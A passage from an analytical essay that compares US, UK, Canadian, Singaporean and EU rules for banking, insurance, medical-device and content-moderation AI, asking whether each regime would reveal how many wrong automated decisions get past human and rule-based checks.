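In principle, a bank can ignore all of this without penalty, because the Federal Reserve and the other agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from managing model risk badly. So an examiner can't fault a bank just for failing to back-test a loan model, but could act if that failure endangered the bank.

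The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models or do business outside traditional community banking.

One change of wording deserves more attention than it is likely to get. Under SR 11-7, model risk meant any harm that might follow when somebody acted on a model's output that was wrong or used it for the wrong purpose. The new definition covers only adverse *financial* consequences. A bank also decides how closely to examine a model partly by the size of the portfolio it affects. When a lender wrongly refuses a good applicant, it loses some interest, while the applicant may lose a house. A bank that follows the new definition could rank a model that makes many such mistakes as low risk. Outcomes analysis won't correct the ranking, because nobody observes whether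 the refused applicants would have repaid. (Fair-lending law still applies, but it concerns discrimination rather than the overall number of wrong refusals.)

### Checks that don't count as models

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic and "deterministic rule-based processes" that don't use such theories. They also exclude generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps.

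Suppose a bank's loan AI and its checks have the same figures as the insurer's. If the AI is a conventional statistical model, the guidance covers it. A fixed rule that blocks loans above a certain amount is not a model, and neither is the loan officer who reviews flagged applications. The guidance excludes a language model that rereads the file, because that model is generative. The confidence threshold might or might not count as a model. If the bank chose it by statistical analysis, there is a theory behind its design, but the bank could also argue that comparing a score with a number is simple arithmetic.

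Suppose a software update disables one of the rules, so the checks stop only 50% of the wrong decisions instead of 75%. Escapes rise from 1,000 to 2,000, and the escape rate from 1.14% to 2.26%. The AI is still right on 96% of applications, so a test of the model alone would show no change. The bank might eventually notice more defaults among the loans it granted, but it would probably look for the fault in the model.

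The guidance covers some interactions between checks. The agencies advise banks to consider the combined risk of models that depend on one another or share data and assumptions. That should include a second statistical model that misses the same bad loans as the first, but it wouldn't include a rule and a loan officer that both miss the same loans.

SR 11-7 came a little closer to covering the human check. It told banks to track *overrides*, the cases in which staff ignore or reverse a model's output, and to analyse how those decisions turned out. Tracking overrides doesn't give an escape rate, but a bank that does it would at least notice if its staff stopped overruling the model. The monitoring passages in SR 26-2 don't mention overrides.

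The same gap affects the search for money laundering. SR 26-2 also replaced a 2021 statement on the models that banks use to detect it. Under the new definition, an alert rule with a fixed dollar amount and no statistical basis isn't a model. Such rules can matter as much as any model, since U.S. Bank was penalized for limiting the alerts from its detection rules. A bank's duty to look for suspicious transactions below its thresholds now has to come from anti-money-laundering law instead of guidance on models.

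Banks often buy their models, and the seller may keep the code and training data secret. The agencies still expect the bank to monitor such a model and compare its output with actual outcomes. The bank can measure the escape rate without the code or training data, because an audit requires only the case files and the decisions, which the bank already has.

### Generative AI in US banks

The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their model risk guidance because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". They told banks to rely on their general risk management instead. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complains that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the concerns themselves. The exclusion is awkward because a bank that hands whole decisions to AI today is likely to use these systems.

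The OCC announced in the companion bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies would soon publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request invites comments but does not impose any duties on banks.

Examiners didn't wait for new guidance before asking banks about AI. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that regulators had begun doing so in routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers in September.

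The most relevant federal text is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners released on November 4. "Super intelligence" is essentially the US government's new name for AI, following an executive order this autumn, so the framework also covers ordinary chatbots and claims software. It is mainly for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

The framework ranks a system by the harm a failure could do, the power the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight, more than by its technical sophistication. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026). This is a better starting point for measuring escapes than SR 26-2 because simple rules with real power get proper attention.

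According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework allows human checks in which a person either approves each output before it takes effect or watches the system with the authority and practical ability to intervene. The bank may base its choice partly on the volume of decisions.

The framework also suggests that monitoring cover both "average performance and low-frequency events that could cause material harm". A bank could do this by tracking an overall escape rate and a separate count of the most serious errors. Its internal reports might also include incidents, control failures and compensation paid to customers, which would give managers much of what they need to judge how well the checks work.

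But the framework describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. According to Morrison Foerster, it creates no new expectations or enforceable requirements for banks. A bank doesn't have to define a separate risk appetite for AI (the amount of risk it is willing to take), so it has no duty to declare a tolerance. If an examiner asks how many wrong decisions get past the reviewers, the bank can reply that it has never measured this. The examiner may criticise that answer under the bank's general duty to manage its risks, but customers will probably never hear of it, because US law keeps examination findings confidential.

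### Financial regulators elsewhere, and US insurance

British rules cover more of the checks. The Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The regulator asks these banks to consider applying their model controls to complex decision rules that materially affect the business, even if the rules don't count as models. The statement's definition of a model also includes qualitative output, so it can cover a language model that returns a written verdict. The bank still chooses its own performance limits, and a named senior manager is responsible for the whole system.

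Canada's banking and insurance regulator includes AI in its definition of a model in Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027. The guideline covers federally regulated insurers as well as banks, so it would probably apply to the insurer in the example if that insurer were Canadian. Firms will have to monitor their models, set their own criteria for acceptable performance and decide in advance how to respond if a model breaches them.

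In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines for all financial institutions on their use of AI, including generative AI and agents. An institution would list its uses of AI, assess how much each one matters, and test and monitor each in proportion. This approach could cover a whole decision process because it starts from how AI is used rather than from a definition of a model. The proposal doesn't require a particular error rate.

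In the United States, each state regulates its own insurers. In December 2023, state insurance commissioners adopted a model bulletin on AI, which many states have since issued. Under it, regulators expect insurers to keep a written programme for managing AI and encourage them to test for errors, bias and drift. The commissioners have also developed an evaluation tool, a set of questions for examiners, which several states have been trying out in 2026. The bulletin sets no limit on errors. The binding duty comes from existing state laws against unfair claims practices, which apply whether a claims handler or an AI refuses a claim.

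A US insurer could therefore follow the bulletin by testing its claims AI on old cases and keeping the results on file. It would have to show them to a regulator on request. It would learn its escape rate only if it sampled the decisions issued after its checks, rather than testing the AI alone.

### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more power over AI than bank regulators do, because manufacturers need its permission to sell most diagnostic software. The manufacturer tests the software, usually on past cases, and FDA judges whether the results are good enough for the intended use. FDA sets no single accuracy threshold for all devices.

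In January 2025 FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. The 67-page document covers risks, data and user interfaces and gives examples of the paperwork FDA wants (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). It was still a draft in May 2026 (Chen, 2026, *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*). FDA planned to finish it in the fiscal year that ended in September, but FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts it on the "B-list", below an "A-list" of higher priorities. Even a final version wouldn't be legally binding, since FDA guidance gives recommendations.

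FDA has moved faster on updates. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is impractical for software that improves several times a year. In August 2025 FDA issued guidance on *predetermined change control plans*. As the law firm Knobbe Martens explains, a plan describes the changes a manufacturer intends to make and how it will assess them. FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again if it follows the plan.

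For example, a plan might allow a company to retrain its X-ray software every year if each new version catches at least 95% of the abnormal films in a reserved test set. The scheme's best feature is that the company proposes the 95% threshold, and FDA accepts or rejects it, before anyone knows the result. The guidance is voluntary, but a company that departs from its authorised plan may need new permission for the change.

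The 95% would still describe only the software's performance, not the hospital's. A radiologist may catch some of the abnormal films that the software misses, or may trust the software so much that they overlook visible abnormalities. The test set may also differ from the hospital's films, as it did for the kidney model that failed its shadow run.

FDA recognises this problem in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which says that retrospective tests and static benchmarks "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". FDA asked manufacturers, hospitals and others how they measure performance after a device goes into use, how they balance human review with automated monitoring, and what prompts them to investigate further. It also asked how users' behaviour changes a device's performance over time, which is relevant to the concern that radiologists may stop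 checking. Comments closed on December 1, 2025. FDA stressed that the request was only for discussion and proposed no policy, so it doesn't require anyone to measure anything.

The industry replied that existing rules are enough. According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the trade association AdvaMed argued against a separate system for AI. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association listed duties that all manufacturers already have, such as collecting feedback, handling complaints and dealing with faulty products. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, added that manufacturers already collect device logs and other data from real use.

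The industry has a reasonable case that FDA doesn't need a new legal framework. But the duties the industry lists are much better at handling known failures than at finding unknown ones. If a program wrongly reports a chest X-ray as normal, the patient goes home reassured and sees no reason to complain. Upheld complaints reveal only a tenth of the insurer's escapes, and a patient is arguably less likely to spot a missed nodule than a customer is to spot a refused claim. Device logs record what the software reported, but they can't show how often it was wrong without a second reading of the films.

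Reports of harm have a similar weakness. The American Hospital Association told FDA that the agency's reporting system has categories for malfunction, injury and death but none for risks particular to AI, such as drift or invented content. Better categories would help investigators find patterns, but they still wouldn't give a rate, because unnoticed misses go unreported and a count of reports has no denominator.

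The Health Innovation Alliance, whose members include patient groups and healthcare providers, wants FDA to keep its current approach but suggests requiring studies of high-risk devices after they go on sale. Such a study could measure the escape rate directly by having radiologists reread a random sample of "normal" results.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, set prices for life and health insurance, or form part of certain medical devices. The list doesn't include settling claims for storm damage to a house, so these duties wouldn't apply to the insurer's AI, even though its mistakes can leave a family without a roof.

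Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, to test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The provider chooses the thresholds, but it must do so before testing, and they must suit the system's purpose.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The declaration goes to the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer"), not to the people it makes decisions about. The choice of metric matters because a provider of X-ray software like that in the Emirates study could declare the negative predictive value of 99.92% and leave out the miss rate, unless an authority objected that the metric was unsuitable.

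Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life. This could reveal drift that tests before sale can't. But the provider may depend on deployers for the data, and deployers may not have rechecked any decisions. For example, a bank that has never audited its loan refusals can't tell the provider how many were wrong.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and those people should be aware that they may trust the output too much. Deployers must assign competent staff to this oversight. Neither has to measure how many wrong decisions the staff approve, so a bank can comply without knowing whether its reviewers catch 75% of errors or 40%.

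The original start date for most of these duties was August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An organisation should check the amended text for the date that applies to its system. Once the duties apply, they are law, and authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching them. (Small companies face the lower of the two.)

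### Published error rates for content moderation

The Digital Services Act, another EU law, comes closest to requiring a public escape rate. Social networks and other online services use AI to decide which posts to remove. Article 15 requires them to publish, at least once a year, "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months and break down the accuracy figures by official language. Small companies are generally exempt.

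Breaking the figures down by language is useful because software that works well in English may do badly in Maltese, and an overall average would hide this. The duty is also enforceable, since the Commission or a national regulator can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act. But the Act sets no maximum error rate, so a platform with a very high error rate can still comply by publishing it.

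The Act also doesn't define the calculation. Suppose an invented platform's AI judges a million posts in six months and acts without human review. It removes 10,000, of which 500 were harmless, and leaves up 990,000, of which 2,000 broke the rules. The platform could truthfully report any of these:

- It was right about 99.75% of all posts.
- 5% of its removals were wrong.
- It failed to remove 17% of the posts that broke the rules.

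The escape rate, as defined for the insurer, is 0.25%, because decisions to leave a post up also count as released decisions. Someone whose post was removed would care more about the 5%, and someone who reports abuse would care more about the 17%.

The platform also has to find its mistakes, and appeals reveal only some of them, as with insurance refusals. If users appeal 1,000 of the 10,000 removals and win 200 times, the platform could report an error rate of 2% of removals, or an overturn rate of 20% of appeals, when the true error rate is 5%. Few people would appeal against a harmful post that stayed up, so appeals would reveal almost none of the 2,000 posts the AI missed. Platforms must separately report how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed, so readers can check whether the error rate is just successful appeals divided by removals. To compare two platforms,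 readers would also need to know how each drew its sample and who judged it.

### Which rules would reveal an escape rate?

| Rules | What the organisation measures | Who sets the limit | How often | Who sees the result | Does it bind? | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks, SR 26-2 | Model output against outcomes | The bank | Depends on the model | Bank, examiners | No | Model accuracy |
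| US national banks, OCC framework | Performance of generative and agentic AI, including rare serious failures | The bank | Depends on the use | Bank, examiners | No | An escape rate, if examiners ask for one |
| UK banks, SS1/23 | Performance of models and perhaps complex rules | The bank | Depends on the model | Bank, regulator | Supervisory expectation | Mainly model accuracy |
| Canadian banks and insurers, E-23 | Performance of models, including AI | The firm | Depends on the model | Firm, regulator | Supervisory expectation from May 2027 | Mainly model accuracy |
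| Singapore, proposed guidelines | Performance of AI in each use | The firm | Depends on the use | Firm, regulator | Not as proposed | Possibly an escape rate |
| US insurers, model bulletin | Errors, bias and drift | The insurer | Not fixed | Insurer, regulator on request | Claims law binds; the bulletin adds no error limit | Model accuracy, unless examiners ask for more |
| US medical devices, permission and change plans | Accuracy of the device | Manufacturer proposes, FDA accepts | Before sale and at planned updates | Manufacturer, FDA | Yes, once FDA authorises the device and plan | Device accuracy |
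| US medical devices, complaints and harm | Known failures | No limit on the rate | As they arise | Manufacturer, FDA | Yes | A count without a rate |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Accuracy before sale, performance afterwards | The provider | Before sale and throughout use | Provider, deployer, authorities | Yes, once the duties apply | Accuracy of the AI |
| EU Digital Services Act | Accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation | Nobody | Yearly, or every six months for the largest | The public | Yes | An error rate whose definition can vary |

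The Digital Services Act is the only entry that makes an error rate public, and it works as well as it does partly because the same platform runs the AI, decides what to remove and hears the appeals. In medicine, the manufacturer knows the software, while the hospital knows what its radiologists did with the result. Knowledge is split the same way between a bank and the company that sells it a loan model. A duty on the manufacturer or seller alone can't produce an escape rate, because someone else does the last check.

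This makes the OCC's framework more promising than its weak legal force suggests. It directs examiners to the bank, which has the case files, employs the reviewers and can sample what it releases. To find the escape rate, an examiner needs to ask how many decisions the bank released in a month, how many of them it drew at random for a careful second review, and how many of the sampled decisions were wrong by its written standard. The insurer could answer at once with 87,400, 1,000 and 11. An organisation that can supply only its model's accuracy has not measured its escape rate, but under most of these regimes it would not have broken any rule.
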